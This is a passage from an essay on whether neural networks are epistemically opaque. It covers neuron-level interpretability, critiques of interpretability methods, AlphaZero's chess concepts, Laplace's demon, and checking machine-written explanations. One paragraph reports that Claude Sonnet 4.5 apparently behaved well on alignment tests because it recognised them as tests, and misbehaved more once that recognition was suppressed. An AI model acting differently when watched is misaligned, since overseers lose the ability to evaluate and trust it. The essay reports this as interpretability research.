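Cammarata made a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. In this estimate, about 90% of cases have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A model with a million neurons would have two million cases, and at the same rate 40,000 to 80,000 of them would not be understood.

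An independent study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), offers similar evidence. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). The two questions seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

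This kind of progress weakens the case for treating unreadable neurons as evidence of representational opacity. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI classified about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Still, some of the apparent strangeness came from the design of particular networks or the way researchers looked at them.

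The percentages in these studies are easy to misread because they are shares of different things.

| Share | What it is a share of | Model |
|---|---|---|
| about a quarter | prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues found the graph satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 50% | test prompts on which the replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues chose the same next token | an 18-layer research model |
| 73% | repairable damage that Tigges and colleagues undid using descriptions of neurons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
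| roughly 90% | positive or negative activity of single neurons, where Cammarata finds one main job | Qwen3-32B |

None of them is the share of a model's computation that people understand. A person could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons work together. In the exclusive-or network, h1 counts the ones and h2 detects that both inputs are 1. But a network with the same hidden units and the output h1 + h2 would give 0, 1, 1 and 3, which is not exclusive or. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

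The studies of single neurons used models whose weights anyone can download. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders do not know whether the techniques would work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

### Plausible explanations of nothing

Before counting these findings as knowledge, one has to rule out that the methods would produce a convincing explanation of any network at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

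Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods, including some that extract features and some that intervene on the network, can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. These networks have learned nothing, so there is no learned algorithm to find. Among 30 million features, a coincidence with a probability of one in a million should turn up about 30 times.

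Researchers can misdescribe a mechanism even when it is real. Addition is an unusually easy case for labelling features, because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of text. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

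Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. The Dallas case does fairly well by this standard. A feature might look like "Texas" by chance, but then replacing it with "California" would be unlikely to change the answer to "Sacramento". The hypothesis that the model only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin does not predict that change either. A list of examples alone is much weaker evidence for a feature's label.

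### Chess concepts that people did not have

The features in the examples so far are familiar things like states and names. Alvarado and Humphreys worried about features that correspond to no human concept. A study of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, looked for such features. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player by learning only from games against itself, so it may have developed features that match no human concept.

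In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the activations of AlphaZero's network. They looked for directions that separated the activations along the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those along the lines it rejected. They kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that they helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in positions it had not seen, and new, meaning that they were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from those of human players.

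Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. They tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people don't have but that is "not beyond human grasp".

The study looked directly for what Humphreys had only suggested might exist, and it found concepts that people could apparently learn. But its sample of four people was very small. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this sort of puzzle.

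The filter is a bigger problem for the philosophical question, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. If AlphaZero also has concepts that nobody can learn from examples, the filter would tend to discard them. The study therefore suggests that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but it provides no evidence about how many are not.

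It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often, but a player can do that by trained intuition, without being able to state the idea behind the moves. Faraday, by contrast, could describe his concept of lines of force, which made it useful to other physicists. A grandmaster who has only a feeling for a position knows something about chess, but perhaps not what the direction in the network represents. O'Loughlin's climate scientists may be in a similar situation.

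### The retreat from complete explanation

While these results were accumulating, some of the field's leaders gave up complete explanation as their immediate goal. Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin's interview with Nanda (2025) describes a shift away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering a model. The more modest hope was that identifying "90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time" would help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

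Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their whole team had changed direction. They wrote that "near-complete reverse-engineering" still felt far out of reach, though they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment. The team would now choose problems for their importance to safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

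One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, a simpler relative of the replacement model that Anthropic used. The team had spent much of 2024 on them. Researchers judged these tools by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. Nobody knew what a given error meant for understanding the model, so a better score did not show that anyone understood it better. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it generally did not.

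Researchers at Anthropic learned something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how most of it worked. The model had misbehaved in 0% of the company's standard alignment tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When the researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that tools for putting a model's internal activity into words have been more tractable.

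Most of the reasons given in these announcements have nothing to do with whether networks are knowable. Lindsey mentions recent incidents of misbehaviour that somebody has to investigate, and newer models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Those would be good reasons to change priorities even if a complete explanation were certain to arrive in twenty years. The remaining reason, that the work has proven difficult, is evidence that complete explanation is not feasible at present. It is weaker evidence that complete explanation will never be feasible, particularly as Cammarata announced a much more hopeful view only weeks before Lindsey's update.

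The change of aims could also make the lack of a complete explanation weaker evidence that none is possible, if few people are trying to explain a whole model. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that a demand for results within ten years would have steered them away from that work.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott

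In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken goal. Their first argument is that years of work have produced a series of promising methods but little that engineers can use. One of their examples is DeepMind's 2023 study of how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers identified parts of the network that pick out the letter of the correct answer, but their account explained only some of what those parts did when the options had other labels.

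Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a large model may take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone can compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp and still keep what matters. They add that scientists do not usually study complex systems from the bottom up, for example by following molecules to forecast the weather or by explaining a decision synapse by synapse. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from high-level patterns of activity and see how these relate to behaviour.

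When DeepMind changed direction, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The DeepMind team concedes a good deal to the first argument, but replies that incomplete understanding has been useful. The Sonnet 4.5 result is a debatable example, because subtracting a direction from a model's activity is close to the high-level methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

The research on neurons supports a different reply. If Cammarata is right, researchers were using the wrong units, so their years of disappointing results are weak evidence about the right ones. This reply depends on a hypothesis that is a few weeks old, and most of the evidence for it comes from one company. The hypothesis must also hold for how neurons combine, which the descriptions of single neurons do not establish.

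The compression argument resembles the one about incompressible networks and has the same weakness, since an explanation need not list every fact that a model has stored. But nobody has shown that the rest of the model can be described briefly. Lindsey and colleagues report massive complexity even for simple prompts, which is a reason to think that some of the rest can't be described briefly.

The criticism is pessimistic, but it does not support essential opacity. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect people to learn a great deal about a large network at a higher level, much as meteorologists understand storms, though they deny that people will understand it by collecting its small mechanisms. This is close to Beisbart's view that networks lack good higher-level descriptions, but Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend where to look for them.

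### Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

Some philosophers have defended mechanistic interpretability because they found other methods too piecemeal. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook criticise the "divide-and-conquer" strategy in explainable AI, in which researchers use separate tools to answer separate questions. One tool highlights the pixels that influenced a decision, and another finds the smallest change that would have reversed it. Even together, such answers do not show how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook call this missing knowledge functional understanding, and argue that society needs it to judge whether a system is safe.

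Some writers recommend studying networks with the strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms. Biologists combine many kinds of experiment, using the results of each to constrain the others, to work out how the parts of an organism are organised. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) divides this work into decomposition, localisation and recomposition. For a network, that means identifying the parts that matter, finding out what each of them does, and showing how they jointly produce the behaviour. Rabiza discusses research from OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that the approach can work.

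An attribution graph decomposes the model into features, assigns each a function, and puts them back together to explain one answer, such as why Haiku said "Austin". But each graph covers a single prompt, so a collection of them is rather like the separate answers that Kästner and Crook complain about. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the connections that hold for every prompt. They succeeded with small sums, where features for pairs of final digits, such as 7 and 8, feed into a feature for answers that end in 5. Elsewhere they found the connections hard to understand. By Kästner and Crook's standard, nobody yet has functional understanding of a large language model, although they would count attribution graphs as a step in the right direction.

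According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation of this kind must concern the model itself and not only its outputs. It must refer to things that exist in the network, describe step by step how they cause the behaviour, and be falsifiable. A graph of a replacement model does not meet these conditions on its own, because its features are units of a different network, but it becomes a candidate once somebody tests it on the original. A simplified story may help a reader understand the Dallas case, but on this view it explains the model only if the steps it describes occur in the model.

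An explanation can meet all these conditions and still be one that no one can understand, because the real mechanism may be too large or too strange. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, to conclude that people can understand such explanations. The AlphaZero study gives the conjecture some support for strange mechanisms but none for large ones, since each of its concepts was a single direction that the researchers could illustrate with a few positions.

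Williams and colleagues add that some of the field's basic concepts, such as "feature," are unsettled. The word can refer to something inside a network, such as a pattern of activity, or to what that pattern represents, such as the state of Texas. A researcher who confuses the two meanings may assume without argument that the pattern represents something. Lindsey and colleagues also call the concept fuzzy and expect it to change as the tools improve.

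The numbers depend on what counts as one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron is easy to interpret if these count as one thing, but if they count as three, it is an example of the old problem of neurons that respond to several things. Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on such decisions but thinks they matter little. That may be true for someone studying how neurons behave, but the decisions matter more to someone who wants to know how much of a model remains unexplained.

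### Whether the unexplained remainder matters

Every explanation of a large model so far has left part of the model unexplained. Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, so the dispute is about whether the unexplained part contains any of these elements.

There is a good argument that a partial explanation is sometimes enough. Somebody who asks why Haiku answers "Austin" and not "Sacramento" seems to want to know about the features for Texas and for capitals. Thousands of other details slightly change the calculation, but they may matter as little here as single molecules do to the temperature of a glass of water. On this view, a high-level description includes only the relevant elements.

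Physicists can ignore the details of how water molecules move because they have a theory that explains why those details average out. There is no such theory for language models, so a researcher has to show, case by case, that the parts of the model left out of an explanation make no difference to the question at hand.

Researchers can sometimes show that the rest of a model can be ignored, as Gao and colleagues did when they tested their circuits with the rest of the model frozen. Tigges and colleagues removed more than nine tenths of the neuron activations with little harm on average. The Dallas experiments show that the "Texas" features matter, but not that everything else can be ignored. The two-step explanation leaves out the direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which is also relevant. The error terms may contain other relevant omissions, and the replacement model's 50% score in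 the smaller model suggests that what it misses often matters to the output.

Average results can also mislead. A 2.9% rise in loss could come from every prediction becoming slightly worse, or from the loss doubling on 2.9% of predictions and staying the same on the others, assuming they all started with the same loss. In the second case, the discarded activations would be irrelevant to most answers but crucial to a few, and anyone seeking assurance would care about those few. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and warn that a search with their present method would probably miss important safety-relevant computation.

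Large models are therefore still epistemically opaque in the weaker sense for most aims, since people do not yet know all the relevant elements. They would be essentially opaque only if people could never understand some relevant part of what is still unexplained. Some parts that were once unexplained, such as the neuron for "John", have since been understood and were not especially strange. The error terms might conceal something that no human could interpret, but so far they only measure how much a particular tool leaves unexplained, and a different tool would leave a different amount.

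If the hopeful account of neurons is correct, most of what remains unexplained is an enormous number of ordinary facts. A person could learn any of these facts but could never hold them all in mind at once. The model would still meet the definition of essential opacity, but only in the weaker of two ways, which also applies to a billion additions. Evidence for the stronger way would be a feature that people could not interpret even after trying different methods and having time to develop new concepts. No one has yet found such a feature, and fewer people may be looking for one now that the large teams are turning to more urgent work.

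## Opaque to whom: people, ideal reasoners and people aided by machines

A feature that no person could interpret might still make sense to some other kind of reasoner. Humphreys's stronger definition allows for this, because it makes opacity relative to the nature of a knower. Whether a network is opaque in this sense therefore depends on the knower, who could be an ideal reasoner, a person working alone, or a person with colleagues and computers.

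### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence so vast that nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke classify kinds of opacity using a more modest version of this intelligence, a demon that can learn the starting conditions of an algorithm, compute vastly faster than any person, and trace errors in hardware and software. They call opacity contingent if it depends on the abilities of a particular knower or community, and fundamental if it would affect any knower. Humphreys's essential opacity counts as contingent, because the demon may easily do what humans by nature cannot.

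If K(X, e, t) again means that X knows element e at time t, their definition of fundamental opacity amounts to this:

∀X ∀t ∃e ¬K(X, e, t)

Under Boge and Grünke's formula, something is fundamentally opaque if, for every knower and every time, there is some relevant element that the knower does not know. The formula contains no possibility operator (◇), because they replace "cannot know" with "never knows" on the grounds that impossible things never happen. But many possible things never happen either. If somebody trained an exclusive-or network and deleted it without looking, nobody would ever know its weights, so the network would be fundamentally opaque under the formula, even though anyone could have understood it in a minute. Boge and Grünke explain the idea better in words, where they say that no knower will ever be able to obtain all the relevant information.

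The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider simulates collisions with about a million lines of code, and the machine instructions compiled from them may be a hundred times as long. The networks that Baldi and colleagues trained on simulated collisions had five hidden layers of 300 units, which gives about 2.4 trillion routes through those layers. The demon could read all the code and follow all the routes. Given the data and the starting weights, it could also repeat every step of training. Boge and Grünke therefore count the opacity of simulations and of training as contingent.

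They accept that going through an algorithm is not the same as understanding it. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan had checked every step of a simulation and still could not say what would have happened if one step had gone differently. But the demon could find out by changing the step and running the computation again. If nothing limited its speed, it could even look for short explanations by trying every program up to a certain length and running time, comparing each with the network on every prompt up to a certain length, and keeping the shortest one that matched. The theorems about how hard it is to find circuits would not limit a reasoner that fast.

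### What the demon might still not know

Boge and Grünke suspect that one kind of opacity, which they call model-opacity, might remain even for the demon. In a case like Boge's, where a network flags collisions that fit no existing theory, the demon could work out exactly which function of the data the network computes, but not which physical theory explains the pattern in the data. Boge and Grünke know of no algorithm that leads from a network's output to the physics behind it, so they speculate that model-opacity is fundamental.

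As in Boge's exclusive-or example, the numbers alone are not enough to tell what they represent. A record of the staircase light's switches and lamp would look the same as the record of a device that checks whether two digits differ. The demon could not tell the two records apart even if there were no network and it studied the data directly. Laplace's original demon could, because it also knew everything about the physical world. So model-opacity limits what anyone can learn from data, but it does not hide anything inside the network. Boge and Grünke hold that no kind of opacity they discuss is unique to machine learning.

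They also give a possible example of fundamental opacity from physics. In Bohmian versions of quantum theory, an elementary particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal. A trained network has no such hidden quantity, since its owner can read any weight or activation.

Training can destroy information, however. In Søgaard's example, a single parameter moves halfway towards 0 or 1 with each training example. Suppose the computer rounds it to three decimal places. Twenty examples can come in 2²⁰ sequences, just over a million, but the parameter has only 1,001 possible final values. At least one value must therefore result from more than a thousand sequences. Nobody who had only that value could tell which sequence produced it, no matter how intelligent they were.

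### Opacity that does not come from the knower

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity neither arises from the knower's limitations nor changes when they do. If both premises are true, those limitations do not explain it. Alvarado calls this kind of opacity agent-neutral and agent-independent, and expects to find it in simulations and machine learning. The paper criticizes accounts that follow Humphreys for attributing opacity to the knower's lack of technical skill, failure to follow good practice, or limited nature.

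The lost training sequence satisfies both premises, but it is an easy case because the information no longer exists. A large program whose code is all available is a harder test. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that software-based science is distinctive because its programs contain many conditional branches, points where a condition determines what the program does next. The number of possible paths through these branches limits what standard methods of error correction can achieve. For example, a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch in every tenth line can have 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

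The number of paths does not depend on who examines the program, which supports Alvarado's first premise. The second premise is roughly true of realistic testers, since a tester who became a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more branches. It is not strictly true, because the demon could test every path and a person with a better method might not need to. If an engineer can prove that no branch affects what any other branch does, testing each branch both ways takes at most 200 tests.

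So the opacity of this program depends on both the knower and the program. Similarly, a child may be unable to reach a shelf because the child is short and the shelf is high, but it may be easier to lower the shelf. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) objects that Humphreys's definition does not show that overcoming an agent's limitations is sometimes the wrong remedy. Simplifying a program helps everyone who reads it, and Gao and colleagues did something similar when they trained language models with few connections.

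Even some claims that seem to be only about networks also refer to a knower. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From apophatic interpretability to accountable explainability*, call opacity a structural feature of complex models, and add that it can resist "stable human understanding" even when a system is deterministic and fully specified. The word "human" leaves open whether the demon would understand such a system.

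### The same network for different purposes

People with equal abilities can also disagree about whether a network is opaque, because which elements are relevant depends on their aim. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, criticise the common assumption that neural networks are opaque in themselves while decision trees and sets of rules are transparent. Some scientists who study human vision consider neural networks more transparent, because they show how units somewhat like brain cells could carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism.

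Facchini and Termine distinguish several forms of opacity. Access opacity is difficulty in finding out how the system itself works. It can apply to the training data, the training procedure or the finished model, and engineers can examine each at several levels of detail. Link opacity is a lack of information about the causes, mechanisms or laws of the phenomenon that scientists use the system to study.

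The demon would face no access opacity if it had all the data and records, but it might still face link opacity, which is close to what Boge and Grünke call model-opacity. Using one word for both seems misleading, because a decision tree with five questions does not become harder to read when a biologist hopes to learn about a mechanism from it. Opacity also depends on purpose, but once someone has specified an aim, it is a matter of fact, not opinion, which elements are relevant to it and whether a given person can know them.

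### People with colleagues and tools

Scientists who use computers can do more than a person working alone but far less than an ideal reasoner. They work in what Humphreys called the hybrid scenario, where a machine's representations have to suit both the computer and the people who use the results. In his automated scenario, machines do all the science, and philosophers can ignore human abilities. He found the automated scenario more interesting but expected the hybrid one to last for the near future.

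ATLAS is a best-case example of the hybrid scenario. The code specific to ATLAS simulations has about 250,000 lines, with some 70,000 lines of commentary as well as manuals and wikis. Automated tests run daily on the components and their combinations. Boge and Grünke conclude that physicists can understand a good deal of the system by dividing the work and putting their results into a form that colleagues can use. Kaminski and colleagues had objected that collaborators and tools add opacity of their own. Boge and Grünke agree but think the remaining opacity may be almost negligible.

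### Models that explain other models

No one annotates a network's weights the way programmers comment their code, but researchers now use language models to write similar descriptions afterwards. In a 2023 OpenAI project, a language model read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. The model then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of some text. The researchers scored the description by comparing these predictions with the neuron's recorded activity.

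The result of such a test depends on which passages are used. If a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to "the American West", the description will almost always distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random ones, but it will wrongly predict a response every time a passage is about Utah. The test by Tigges and colleagues, which used descriptions to repair the damage from switching off a neuron, is harder to pass.

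Another kind of tool works directly on a model's activations. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues reported training language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in English. These "activation oracles" could recover information that further training had put into a model, even when that information did not appear in the text the model was processing. The best oracles matched or beat earlier methods of looking inside a model on four tasks, and were the best method of any kind on three of them.

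A tool that translates a model's activity into English could produce a correct translation by guessing from the prompt. When the model is answering a question about Dallas, for example, the translation might mention Texas only because Texas is a likely guess. Researchers can guard against this by hiding information in the model that can't be guessed from the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did. They could also replace the activity for Texas with the activity for California and see whether the translation changes.

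Schliesser points out that current language models also lack insight into their own machinery. So although it would be simpler to ask a model how it reached an answer, its account needs as much testing as one from another model.

### An explainer that also needs explaining

If the translator is itself a large network, it is not obvious that people gain any knowledge from it. The worry takes the form of a regress:

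1. To know how network A works, people need a description from network B.
2. To know that the description is right, they have to know how B works.
3. B is as opaque as A.
4. So they need a description of B from another network, and so on without end.

Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, concludes that answers are fragile when nobody can survey the steps behind them, and that a skilled person has to check them. The essay starts from an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao about AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems. Tao compared such a system to a helicopter that takes people straight to the answer, so that they learn nothing from the journey, and complained that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". People could build machines to check the answers, but Schliesser argues that those machines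 would also have what the essay calls Humphreys opacity, so the problem would become endemic.

Schliesser compares this to government. Rousseau observed in 1755 that the ruler of a nation, unlike the head of an estate, cannot survey everyone in it. The ruler therefore appoints officials but cannot survey them either, and any inspectors who watch them add further opacity. When Schliesser returned to the subject in June 2026, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, argued that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but as far as anyone knows, no auditor could trace how a language model produced its output. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out future developments that would make a model's steps easier to audit.

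The June essay also says that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorders that help investigators explain air crashes. This is only partly right. A company that has kept the weights, the prompt and the random choices made during a run can usually repeat the run and record every activation, which is far more detail than a flight recorder provides. But a flight recorder stores quantities that investigators understand, such as speed and altitude, whereas most of the numbers in a network's record mean nothing to a reader until somebody interprets them.

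### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have faced a similar problem with computers since 1977. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask when a person can know a theorem from a computer's output. Appel and Haken's program for the four-colour theorem ran for more than a month to check 1,834 cases. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only empirically, because they rely on the premise that carefully written programs give true results.

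Duede and Davey side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, who compared a program like Appel and Haken's to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma this morning relies on the reasoning she remembers without first testing her memory, unless she has a reason to doubt it. Appel and Haken's program carried out the same reasoning they would have carried out themselves, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which case it was examining and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, and hold that its output can give people mathematical knowledge.

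Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake in tests, and it classifies all 1,834 cases as colourable. This is strong evidence for the four-colour theorem, but they deny that it gives anyone mathematical knowledge, because nobody knows what reasoning, if any, the network has carried out. They say the same of a mathematical genius with an excellent record whose explanations nobody can follow.

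An opaque system can still lead to knowledge if people can check what it produces. In a 2023 study, a language model wrote programs that searched for large sets of points in which no three distinct points add up to zero modulo 3. The search found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from the previous record of 496, and mathematicians confirmed that it had the required property.

Sometimes a machine-written proof is too long for any person to check. Duede and Davey's solution is a second program that checks the proof line by line. If one line is P and another is "P implies Q", the program allows Q as a new line, and it rejects any line that does not follow by a standard rule. This checker can be simple enough for people to understand completely, even if the proof has a billion lines and came from a network that nobody understands. People then know that the theorem is true because they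 understand the checker. Quanta Magazine reported in June 2026 that checkers also let mathematicians split a problem into small pieces and reassemble the solutions, confident that each piece is correct.

This deals with Tao's complaint about confidence but not with the missing journey. A checked proof of a billion lines could leave everyone certain that a theorem is true but unable to say why.

### Checking an explanation without trusting its source

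Proof-checking shows that the second premise of the regress is wrong. People can know that a description is right without knowing how its source works, if they can check the description itself. If an opaque model had supplied the explanation of what h2 does in the exclusive-or network, setting h2 to zero would have confirmed it just as well.

Duede and Davey leave open whether transparent checkers could do the same job outside mathematics. For explanations of networks, that depends on the kind of check.

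| Claim | Where it comes from | How people check it | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-colour theorem | a transparent program | by understanding the program's method | that the claim holds in every case |
| All 1,834 cases are colourable | an opaque network | by its record on other graphs | that the claim is probably true |
| A theorem with a very long proof | an opaque model | with a transparent proof-checker | that every step is valid |
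| What a neuron responds to | an opaque model | by predictions and interventions | that the description works on the cases tested |
| How a small network computes its answers | any source | by using the account to prove a minimum accuracy | that the network is at least that accurate over all inputs |

The last row describes the method that Wu and colleagues used on networks that combine reorderings of five objects. It comes close to proof-checking, because the guarantee covers every input and does not depend on who thought of the explanation. Nobody has a comparable method for large language models, so people have to rely on interventions and predictions for a sample of inputs.

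Checking a sample also reveals little about omissions. A checker rejects a machine-written proof that leaves out a necessary step, but if a machine-written explanation of a network leaves out a unit that responds to one secret pattern, every statement in it may still be true and pass every test. Assurance would require checking that the explanation is complete, which is much harder than checking its statements.

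When a model makes the predictions, as in OpenAI's project, comparing them with recorded activity is simple arithmetic, so that part of the check is transparent. But accurate predictions show only that the description was informative to a machine. Two language models might share associations that people lack, so a phrase that lets one of them predict exactly when a neuron will respond might mean little to a human reader. The remedy is to have people make some of the predictions too. Otherwise, the work begins to resemble Humphreys's automated scenario, in which machines explain networks to one another.

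People can check only a small share of the descriptions of a large model's neurons, but they can infer something about the rest from that share. Suppose a machine has described all of a model's million neurons. If researchers test 1,000 descriptions chosen at random and 950 pass, they can be fairly confident that between 93 and 97% of all the descriptions would pass. They know this from their own evidence, not merely from the machine's testimony. But roughly 50,000 of the untested descriptions are probably wrong, and the researchers do not know which ones. For any neuron they have not tested, they have a report from a source with a good record, like the reports of Burge's genius. Duede and Davey do not count such a report as mathematical knowledge, but scientists routinely accept this sort of evidence.

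### Which sense of "impossible" applies to which knower

The four readings of "impossible" in Humphreys's definition correspond to different knowers. The table gives the result for a large language model.

| Knower | Is it impossible to know every relevant element? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasoner, including the demon | no, if the aim is to know the network's own computation | the demon can run it, change it and search for descriptions of it, and lacks only information that the network does not contain |
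| People with any help | nobody has shown that it is | people can test explanations without understanding the machine that wrote them, but some explanations may be too complex to grasp |
| People without help | yes, if every step is relevant | there are too many steps for a lifetime |
| People with today's tools | yes, for most aims | explanations are incomplete and some are wrong |

The second row depends on what counts as knowing something with help. If being able to look something up is enough, a person with a complete and accurate library of descriptions would know every element it describes. If knowing requires holding all the elements in mind at once, the model would remain essentially opaque to people even with such a library.

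Some of the descriptions might also be impossible for any reader to understand. A machine could produce a description of one feature that predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly but contains ten thousand conditions with no apparent pattern. Other machines might fail to simplify it, although a later attempt could still succeed.
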